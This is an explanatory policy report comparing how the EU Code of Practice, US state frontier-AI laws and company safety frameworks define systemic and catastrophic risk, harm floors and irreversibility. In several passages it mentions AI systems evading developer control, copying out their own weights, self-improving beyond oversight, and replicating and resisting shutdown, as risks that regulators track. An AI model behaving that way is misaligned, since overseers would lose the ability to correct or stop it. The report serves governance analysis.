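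A company that signs the Code must always identify four specified risks as systemic. It must also compile its own list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, study their characteristics and sources, and decide on that basis which are systemic.

Samwald and colleagues divide the characteristics into essential and contributing ones. The three essential characteristics restate the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can propagate at scale across the value chain. The six contributing characteristics are new:

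| Contributing characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with model capabilities or may appear at their frontier |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as the model reaches more users |
| High velocity | The harm can arrive faster than measures against it |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes persist, and undoing them takes extraordinary effort, resources or time, or is impossible |
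| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

The wording on reversal includes changes that people could undo only at extraordinary cost. Like the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, it does not specify how high that cost must be.

In the Code, the contributing characteristics "inform" the identification of risks. No number of them is sufficient, and none has a fixed weight, so irreversibility alone doesn't decide whether a harm is a systemic risk. The characteristics serve as evidence in unclear cases. A company must describe its identification process in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and would probably find it hard to justify leaving out a fast, cascading and irreversible risk.

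For example, the harm from AI-generated intimate images can be very hard to reverse, because copies keep circulating after the first site deletes them. But if small, freely available models can make equally convincing images, the risk may fail the essential test of being specific to high-impact capabilities, however irreversible the harm is. A gradual concentration of political power might be too slow to count as high-velocity, but a company could still find it systemic if the risk depended on frontier capabilities and met the other essential tests.

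### The four specified risks

This weighing does not apply to the four specified risks. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

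For CBRN and cyber offence, Samwald and colleagues account for severity by including models that make an attack's potential impact much greater, as well as models that make an attack much easier. A model that helped an expert make a more lethal weapon would therefore count even if it were useless to a beginner. The definition of manipulation doesn't require that many people be misled, because misleading one minister may matter as much as misleading a million voters.

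None of the four definitions requires irreversibility. Even the Code's definition of loss of control omits the International AI Safety Report's condition that control must be very hard to regain. If operators went an hour without being able to reliably shut down a model, the episode could fit the Code's definition but not the Safety Report's.

### Tiers, estimates and reporting deadlines

For each of the four specified risks, a company must define tiers and explain which precautions each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable and describe model capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use a different test if tiers are unsuitable. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. OpenAI has written some of its tiers for the Code.

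A tier might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. That threshold describes what the model can do, but doesn't specify whether the network runs a bookshop or a water supply. Companies may add risk estimates to their tiers, but they don't have to.

At another stage, the Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, as a verbal rating, a matrix or numbers. One example format combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. This format has no separate entry for reversibility, so damage to a warehouse that its owner can rebuild and damage to a wetland that nobody can restore would look the same if the estimates in euros matched.

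Reversibility comes back in the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
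| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These limits make more sense as a measure of how much authorities can still do after an incident. Prompt warning may help them protect other parts of a network or stop an intruder, but it can't help someone who has already died. The limits do not rank the harms by severity. A death is irreversible, but the company has five times as long to report it as to report the infrastructure failure. The limit is also the same for one death as for a thousand, unless the incident also falls into a more urgent class.

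The two-day limit is hard to apply in practice. A company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the disruption, but Samwald and colleagues do not extend this allowance for suspicion to whether the disruption is irreversible. After two days, engineers may not know whether they can restore the system. Reporting early anyway would be safer.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so it can count as resolved even if the harm is permanent.

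### How the characteristics changed between drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and colleagues, had a longer list of attributes but no reversibility. A month later the same group added it in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The main changes were:

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
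|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of a risk | Origin, actor, intent, novelty, probability against severity, speed, visibility, course of events | Speed, cascading effects, irreversibility, asymmetric impact | The same four, plus dependence on capability and on reach |
| Risks on the required list | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination, loss of human oversight | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation |
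| Basis for tiers | Severity | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, use, or a combination | Capabilities, with optional additions |

The first draft's attributes were mostly descriptive. Knowing that a risk is intentional or has no precedent helps an analyst study it, but doesn't show that it is serious. The four attributes in the second draft are all reasons for concern. The drafters used them to choose the risks on their list and encouraged companies to use them to look for other risks.

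The second draft also had three practical tests: whether major international documents already recognised a risk, whether someone had shown how to assess it, and whether a model provider could do so. Risks that have already been studied are more likely to pass. The final text does not include these tests among its characteristics.

The final text no longer uses severity to define risk tiers, although irreversibility was added to the factors for identifying risks. Under the first draft, companies would have sorted dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards. The drafters asked readers what those tiers should be and whether severity was the best approach. The second draft allowed tiers based on expected harm, and its drafters hoped for a fixed scale that would make companies comparable. The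 final text requires companies to define tiers by capabilities and does not require a common scale. This is probably because a company can test a model's capabilities before release, while the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 2 commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 for those whose models have systemic risk. It also dropped the earlier drafts' numerical performance indicators. One indicator in the second draft would have measured the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable risk tier.

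### Whether the list favours speculative risks

Some critics of the four specified risks think companies should start with harms already happening. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers to download, had objected to the selected risks since the first draft of the Code, and did so again for the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed regular updates to the Code, arguing that they would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

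The changes to the list partly support this objection. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the first two lists but is not one of the final four risks. The final text instead includes it among the examples that companies must consider when they look for further risks, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of these kinds. It can't do so for loss of control, although the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems were not yet capable of the scenarios it describes under that name.

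The first reply is that, under the legal definition, systemic-risk duties cover risks specific to the most advanced models. The chairs asked the Commission to make this clear in its enforcement priorities. Discrimination by a hiring system is often just as possible with a simpler model, and the Act's high-risk rules and other EU laws deal with it directly. Leaving a harm out of the four systemic risks therefore doesn't imply that it is minor.

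The second reply is that if a harm is irreversible, waiting for a documented case means accepting the first one. Samwald and colleagues cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a risk, and they ask companies to consider current trends in AI development. Calling all four risks "speculative" is also inaccurate, given the Safety Report's evidence on phishing and virology.

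The legal reply is a good reason to leave discrimination mainly to other rules, but it is weaker for harms that become much worse with frontier models. A highly capable model might discriminate in subtler ways across many products at once. The reply about timing justifies early attention to irreversible harms, but it doesn't justify the whole list, because the damage from some cyberattacks is easy to repair. It also supports attention to documented harms that are hard to undo, such as the circulation of intimate images. A better argument for the four listed risks is that a provider of a frontier model can test for them and that their worst forms could be very severe. That argument depends on judgements about capability and severity as well as reversibility.

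### Enforcement since August 2026

Under the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

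An order to withdraw a model works best while the provider still controls the weights. The Code treats the method of release as a possible source of risk and suggests initially withholding the weights as one precaution.

The Commission enforces the Act, but the Code is voluntary. A company that has not signed the Code can show compliance in another way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines in days. A draft guide to serious incidents from the European Commission (2025) does not clarify this requirement for general-purpose models with systemic risk, because it covers high-risk systems instead.

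The Act does not require providers to rate reversibility. If a provider overlooked an irreversible harm, the Commission would have to show that the provider had breached its general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could cite the contributing characteristics to support that argument, but the provider could reply that the risk lacked an essential characteristic.

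## Harm floors: minimum deaths and dollars in US law and company policy

California, New York and Illinois, unlike the EU, set harm floors in their laws on frontier models. A harm floor is a minimum number of casualties or amount of property damage, and the largest developers must assess and manage the risk of harms above it. This avoids the problem of an unweighted list of factors, because a developer can compare a possible disaster with a number.

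California acted first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The act, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

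New York began with a higher floor of 100 casualties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. An amendment that reached the New York State Senate (2026) in January replaced that definition with California's, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Illinois used the same definition in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

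Developers set floors before any of these laws passed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a floor of about the same size, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, has a much lower one. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) covered catastrophic risk as California defines it, along with other risks. The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

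| Law or policy | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 (since replaced) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | No such condition |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | No such condition |
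| xAI, August 2025 | "more than one hundred deaths" | "over $1 billion in damages" | No such condition |
| California, SB 53, September 2025 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" | "at least one billion dollars of damages to rights in money or property" | No such condition |
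| xAI, December 2025 | California's definition, among other risks | California's definition, among other risks | Yes, for that definition |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property" | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | Yes |
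| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | Yes |

The floors are less comparable than they look because they count different harms. The three state laws count serious injuries but don't define them, while xAI's August 2025 floor counted only deaths. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts all economic damage, so lost production during a long power cut would count in full. The state laws require the loss to be to property, which can be intangible but doesn't include the value of shares. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing failure that cut a company's market value by $1 billion might have counted as a catastrophe.

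California's floor now serves as a model for other proposals, such as Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal that recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. A separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, still uses the higher figure of 100 people.

### Conditions besides the floor

Computing power and revenue, not the harm floor, determine which companies have duties. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. A small company that used less computing power has none of these duties, even if its model could help to kill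 a million people. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may need another law later.

The type of incident matters too. For a risk to be catastrophic under any of the three state laws, the frontier model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
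- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes some very large harms. Suppose hospitals let a model set drug doses, and an ordinary error in one update kills 200 patients. That is four times the floor, but the error is not murder or assault, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. The original RAISE Act might have covered this case because it included crimes that require only recklessness or gross negligence. The list also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a human hacker supervises throughout, even if it ruins a power grid.

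Some reporting duties apply far below the floor. A developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes even one death or bodily injury. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if an AI agent stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the amount alone would probably not make the theft reportable.

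### Why OpenAI has two floors

The harm floor in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money as the one in its Frontier Governance Framework, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion. A poison-gas attack that killed 300 people would be well above the Frontier Governance Framework's floor but well below the Preparedness Framework's.

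The documents differ because they serve different purposes. OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, including those under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It can't ignore a risk of 60 deaths in that framework, because SB 53 covers it. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, and OpenAI says the definitions in it may therefore differ from the legal ones. Severe harm is one of five criteria that OpenAI uses to choose which capabilities to track most closely. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

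Keeping the documents separate may give OpenAI a legal advantage. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to comply with its own published framework. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might not carry the same penalty.

The lower floor is also only part of OpenAI's definition. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of severe harm "including" those above 50 deaths or $1 billion, and harmful manipulation is one of its four risk categories. An influence campaign could distort an election without killing anyone or damaging property. OpenAI has to include such risks because the EU's Code has no harm floor and always classifies manipulation as a systemic risk.

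The two floors lead to some of the same tests. The Frontier Governance Framework's middle tier for biological and chemical threats has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. Both depend on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Such a test can show that a novice gets further with the model than without it, but not whether the resulting attack would kill 60 people or 6,000. The floor influences which scenarios OpenAI considers much more than what it measures.

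### What counts as a single incident

The words "arising from a single incident" exclude harm that reaches the floor only when separate incidents are added together. Suppose criminals use AI agents to cheat 200,000 people out of $10,000 each. Theft by false pretence is on the list of conduct, and the victims lose $2 billion in total, but each theft is only $10,000. If an agent instead stole $1.1 billion from one bank in a single operation, that smaller loss would exceed the floor. Gradual harms, such as the loss of skills or wages described in the International AI Safety Report, don't arise from any incident.

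A single incident can have many victims in many places. The release of a pathogen is one incident even if the epidemic lasts two years, and a piece of malware that spreads by itself could be one incident with a million infected computers. The clause therefore covers harm that grows from one cause but excludes harm that builds up only through repeated acts. An explosion that kills 51 people in one building also qualifies, so the law is not limited to harms that spread.

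The wording is unclear for cases in between. None of the three laws defines "incident" by itself, although all of them define "critical safety incident" for reporting purposes. A prosecutor could reasonably call it one incident if one agent ran all 200,000 frauds in a night from a single instruction, but would find that hard if 5,000 criminals ran their own copies over a year. Insurance disputes raised the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when courts spent years on whether the destruction of the World Trade Center's twin towers was one occurrence or two.

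A lawyer could also argue that, grammatically, the clause applies only to property damage and that deaths may come from separate events. That reading is weak because the same clause introduces the list of conduct. If it didn't apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either, and any foreseeable risk to more than 50 people would count.

The original RAISE Act had no such clause. It required harm to result from a weapon or from criminal conduct by a model, but a court could have considered adding up the losses from many crimes. New York removed that possibility when it adopted California's wording.

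The clause is reasonable because a model may have hundreds of millions of users, and even a fairly safe product may contribute to 50 serious injuries over several years. A floor based on the total would eventually measure a product's popularity, and companies would struggle to predict a total that depends on thousands of unrelated events. Under the clause, however, 200,000 ruined households can count for less than one robbed bank. HUDERIA handles such harms better because its assessors look for impacts that add up across similar systems, but it has no floor to enforce.

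### Two hazards with the same chance of passing the floor

A floor records whether a harm is large enough to count, but not how far above the floor it may go. This can hide a large difference between two hazards. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of causing a loss above $1 billion, and that losses above the floor follow a Pareto law, a common model for quantities with rare but very large extremes. If the floor is u, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x, once it has passed the floor, is

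(u/x)ᵃ

The higher the exponent a, the faster larger losses become rarer and the closer most losses stay to the floor, u. A low exponent leaves enormous losses fairly likely. Every such loss exceeds u, so the mean loss is u plus the chance of exceeding each larger amount, integrated over all those amounts. If a is greater than 1, this equals u + u/(a − 1), or a·u/(a − 1).

| Once the loss has passed $1 billion | Hazard A (a = 3) | Hazard B (a = 1.2) |
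|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.26 billion | $1.78 billion |
| Mean loss | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Chance that the loss exceeds $100 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 250 |
| Share of the mean that comes from losses above $100 billion | 0.01% | About 40% |

If each hazard has a 1% chance per year of passing the floor, the expected annual loss from such events is $15 million for hazard A and $60 million for hazard B. Their typical disasters look similar, and most of hazard B's additional danger comes from events that nobody has seen yet, so a company that had seen one or two disasters of each kind might not notice the difference.

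If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Real losses are finite, so the analyst has to cap them, and the average depends heavily on the cap. For an exponent of 0.8, the mean is about $16 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and $46 billion with a cap of $100 trillion. A harm whose mechanism has no early limit is more likely to follow this pattern, although nobody has enough data on AI disasters to estimate an exponent.

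All of these hazards could count as catastrophic risks under SB 53 and carry the same duties. A second, higher floor would help distinguish them. If a loss passes $1 billion, the chance that it also passes $200 billion is 1 in 8 million for hazard A and about 1 in 580 for hazard B. OpenAI's two floors could therefore provide more information together than either does alone, if the company estimated the chance of passing each one and compared the results.

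### Clarity, enforcement and focus

The main advantage of a floor is clarity. A developer knows that it must consider a nerve-agent attack on a crowded station but not an offensive joke. After a disaster, investigators can count the deaths and estimate the damage in dollars, so there is less to dispute than with a term such as "significant impact".

The minimum death count is hard to apply precisely before a disaster, because nobody can forecast whether an attack would kill 49 people or 51. The law also requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" without setting a minimum probability, so two developers can agree on how many people an attack would kill but disagree on whether the risk counts. The floor still works well for scenarios far above it, such as an epidemic, or far below it, such as a spelling mistake, and these may be common enough to make it useful.

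The laws can work despite this imprecision because enforcement rarely depends on the forecast. California's Attorney General can penalise a large developer for publishing no framework, breaking its own framework, misleading the public about it or failing to report an incident, without proving that a model would have killed more than 50 people. However, this approach places fewer limits on the risk itself. The original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required a court to judge the danger. The amended version replaced that ban with transparency duties. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

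A floor also has a political use, because a law limited to disasters is easier to defend against the charge that it will burden ordinary software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes how legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They excluded losses in share value, dropped a requirement for independent audits and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But a legislature that uses a floor to keep a law narrow also leaves harms below the floor to other laws, which may not exist or may not suit AI.

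Inflation will gradually lower California's $1 billion floor in real terms unless the legislature changes it. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but its review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets the floor.

None of the three definitions accounts for reversibility either. An AI agent's cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of equipment would exceed the floor even if the owners could replace the equipment within a year. A similar attack that permanently erased a nation's historical archives might not reach it, because records that nobody can sell are hard to value in dollars.

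In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the definition that follows sets only one floor. A company may take more care over a risk of a million deaths than over a risk of 51, and its framework may include several tiers, but the floor gives it no reason to do either.

### Limits that tighten as the number of deaths rises

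Regulators of dangerous industries set tolerable-risk limits, which are the highest probabilities they will accept for accidents of a given size. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed that the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of people and also refers to a single event, but it doesn't include a frequency.

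Dutch authorities went further for sites that handle dangerous substances. For many years, their guideline limited the probability of an accident that kills at least N people to 10⁻³/N² per year, starting at ten deaths. The limit was 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowered the limit a hundredfold. A tenfold reduction would have been enough to hold expected deaths constant, so the guideline was deliberately stricter about large disasters.

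A limit of this kind can distinguish hazards that a floor treats alike. Consider two hazards that each have a 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing at least 100 people, a tenth of what the Dutch guideline allows. Suppose deaths above 100 follow a Pareto law, with an exponent of 3 for the first hazard and 1.2 for the second. The first stays within the guideline at every higher death toll, so the regulator would accept it. The second exceeds the guideline from about 1,800 deaths upwards, so the regulator would reject it.

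However, a regulator needs a believable probability to apply such a limit. Chemical plant operators can draw on decades of records of leaking valves and failed pumps, but developers of frontier models have no comparable record of AI disasters. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of the evidence. If a law required a probability below 1 in 10 million, a company could probably meet it by choosing favourable assumptions, and a regulator would have little data to dispute them.

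A legislature could compromise between a single floor and a full set of probability limits by setting several floors, for example at 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths, and requiring stronger safeguards at each. Developers would still have to judge how bad a scenario could become, but they would not have to claim to know its probability to the nearest factor of ten.

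## Irreversibility as an entry test at Meta and OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI considered whether harm could be repaired when they chose which risks their frontier safety frameworks would cover. A risk that fails this entry test gets no threshold or required safeguards under the framework, even if the company tests for it elsewhere. None of the minimum harm levels in US law depends on whether the damage can be repaired.

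OpenAI introduced its test in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures before each major release and prepares safeguards for, and Research Categories, which it only studies. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". In a footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed these criteria. Meta (2025) had published that framework ten weeks earlier, and it sets four criteria that a risk must meet to be included.

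| Criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the catastrophe, with at least one scenario along it that Meta can simulate | There is a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Catastrophic (Meta) or severe (OpenAI) | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | A plausible scenario would cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage |
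| Net new | Existing tools don't allow the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | The same, but the comparison is with tools other than frontier AI, such as those available in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the catastrophic impacts at once, or cannot avoid them because no feasible measure would remedy them | The same test, but for "severe harms" |

OpenAI's only new criterion is measurability, which Meta had partly covered by requiring a scenario that it can simulate. OpenAI also removed irreversibility from the severity criterion. Meta mentions it in both the severity criterion and the last one, although the phrase "potentially irreversible" in the severity criterion probably excludes very little.

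Meta renamed its framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in 2026. The new version keeps all four criteria almost word for word and adds loss of control to the original areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It defines loss of control as people losing control of AI systems that they "cannot feasibly regain", so irreversibility is part of the definition, as it is in the International AI Safety Report. Meta tests for less final outcomes, namely losing its ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor one in operation. Engineers might repair a broken monitor in an hour. Meta connects these outcomes to catastrophic harm by assuming that such harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended, so loss of control meets the last criterion largely by assumption.

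### What "instantaneous or irremediable" lets through

Because of the word "or", a harm fails the criterion only if it is both slow and remediable. An immediate harm passes even if it is fully repairable, as does an irremediable harm that takes decades.

Readers can easily take the rule to be stricter than it is, partly because of how Meta explains it. In its 2026 framework, Meta says the four criteria may leave out some harms, such as those that could "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". But a gradual harm with no remedy meets the last criterion as written, and so does a partly remediable harm that happens immediately. To match the criterion, Meta should have written "and" instead of "or". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* likewise begins by describing a shift towards "severe, novel, and irreversible harm", although it then lists the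 fifth criterion correctly.

Meta and OpenAI also use "irremediable" in an unusual sense, applying it to an outcome whose harms are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them. In the UN Principles on business and human rights, the word describes harm from which nobody can restore the victims. Suppose someone releases a pathogen that takes three weeks to cause illness. The release is the outcome, and the illness is the harm. If health services have a vaccine that works after exposure, the illness is not inevitable, so the release is not irremediable in Meta and OpenAI's sense, although any death would be permanent.

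On this reading, both halves of the criterion cover harms for which a response after the event would fail, either because the harm comes too fast for anyone to respond or because there is time to respond but nothing useful to do. These harms overlap with irreversible harms but are not the same, as the following four cases show.

| Case | Do people feel it at once? | Is it beyond remedy? | Result |
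|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | Yes | Yes, for the dead | Passes on both grounds |
| Large power cut that engineers can repair | Yes | Mostly not | Passes |
| Gradual loss of trust in elections | No | Experts could disagree | Depends on the assessor |
| Runaway self-improvement | Probably not | Possibly | Passes, according to OpenAI |

A chemical attack easily meets the irreversibility criterion in OpenAI's entry test. It could still fail another criterion, for example if no plausible attack of that kind would kill or gravely injure thousands of people.

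Suppose attackers use a model to cut off electricity in several countries, businesses lose $300 billion in a week, and engineers then restore the whole network. The power cut passes the entry test because the harm is immediate. Read literally, the EU AI Act's condition of a serious *and* irreversible disruption would exclude it, since power is fully restored.

Loss of trust in elections is harder to classify. If voters see fabricated stories for ten years and slowly stop believing official results, the harm doesn't occur on any particular day. Its classification then depends on whether feasible remedies exist, so an assessor who believes that public audits and better journalism can rebuild trust will exclude the risk. Neither company specifies how much evidence a remedy needs or who has to be able to carry it out. A remedy that is feasible in the second year may also stop being feasible by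 the tenth.

In runaway self-improvement, an AI system speeds up AI research, which produces a better system that speeds up research further. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could then appear faster than its oversight practices can handle. The harm need not be immediate, so the risk has to qualify as irremediable. OpenAI calls it "potentially irremediable", but its criterion omits "potentially" and requires the harm to be inevitable once the outcome has occurred. OpenAI was probably right not to require proof, because nobody could provide it before the event. But the loss of trust in elections is also potentially irremediable, so if OpenAI excludes that risk, it has to do so under one of the other four criteria.

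### What OpenAI added and removed

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework in December 2023. When it later introduced the five criteria, it kept biological, chemical and cyber capabilities in the tracked group and moved several others out.

| Capability | Status from April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement, formerly part of "model autonomy" | Tracked Category | A distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, with its own tests |
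| Autonomous replication and adaptation, also formerly part of "model autonomy" | Research Category | The threat models are not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Much of the knowledge is classified, and a weapon needs fissile material and special equipment |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | It does not fit the criteria, and many of its problems need solutions at the level of society |

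The fifth criterion explains few of these decisions. Few harms are more instantaneous or less remediable than a nuclear explosion, but OpenAI dropped nuclear risk because it could not fully study it outside a classified setting. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown, could also be very hard to undo. OpenAI left it out because its account of how the harm would happen was not ready, and it plans to track the capability later if that changes. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations", which fits the resulting list better than irreversibility does.

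Persuasion is the only risk that the fifth criterion might have excluded, but OpenAI does not say which criterion it fails. OpenAI writes that the framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", which suggests that the problem was severity. An influence campaign need not kill anyone or cause measurable economic loss. Persuasion may also be hard to test before release, because its effect depends on who hears the message and how often.

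OpenAI's remark about society-level solutions is less convincing as a reason to remove persuasion. Defence against an epidemic also depends on governments and hospitals, and OpenAI includes better public policy and pandemic preparedness among its responses to the most serious biological threats, yet it still tracks biological capabilities. None of the five criteria asks whether the remedy lies outside the company. An outside remedy could even be a reason for early warning, since governments need time to prepare.

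OpenAI still addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also continues to study how persuasive its models are. But none of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards before a release.

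### How manipulation came back

OpenAI (2026) covered harmful manipulation again 13 months later, in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to always treat manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI could not apply its own entry test to it. OpenAI describes the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. This is close to what it had removed from the Preparedness Framework.

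OpenAI's new framework covers manipulation in much less detail than the other risks. It sets out three capability tiers, with descriptions and examples, for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but has only one paragraph on manipulation, which calls the approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, since many of the risks come from how people use a model in a campaign.

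The Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI's paragraph on influence operations contains none. The published framework is only a summary of the document that OpenAI keeps under the Code, so the full version may contain more. Influence operations are hard to identify from a single output, because a persuasive essay looks much the same whether a student or a foreign intelligence service asked for it. The campaign becomes visible only when hundreds of accounts start posting. Calling the area new is slightly odd, because OpenAI's first framework had a persuasion category, in which the company rated its o1 model "Medium" in 2024.

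### Why the filter may be reasonable

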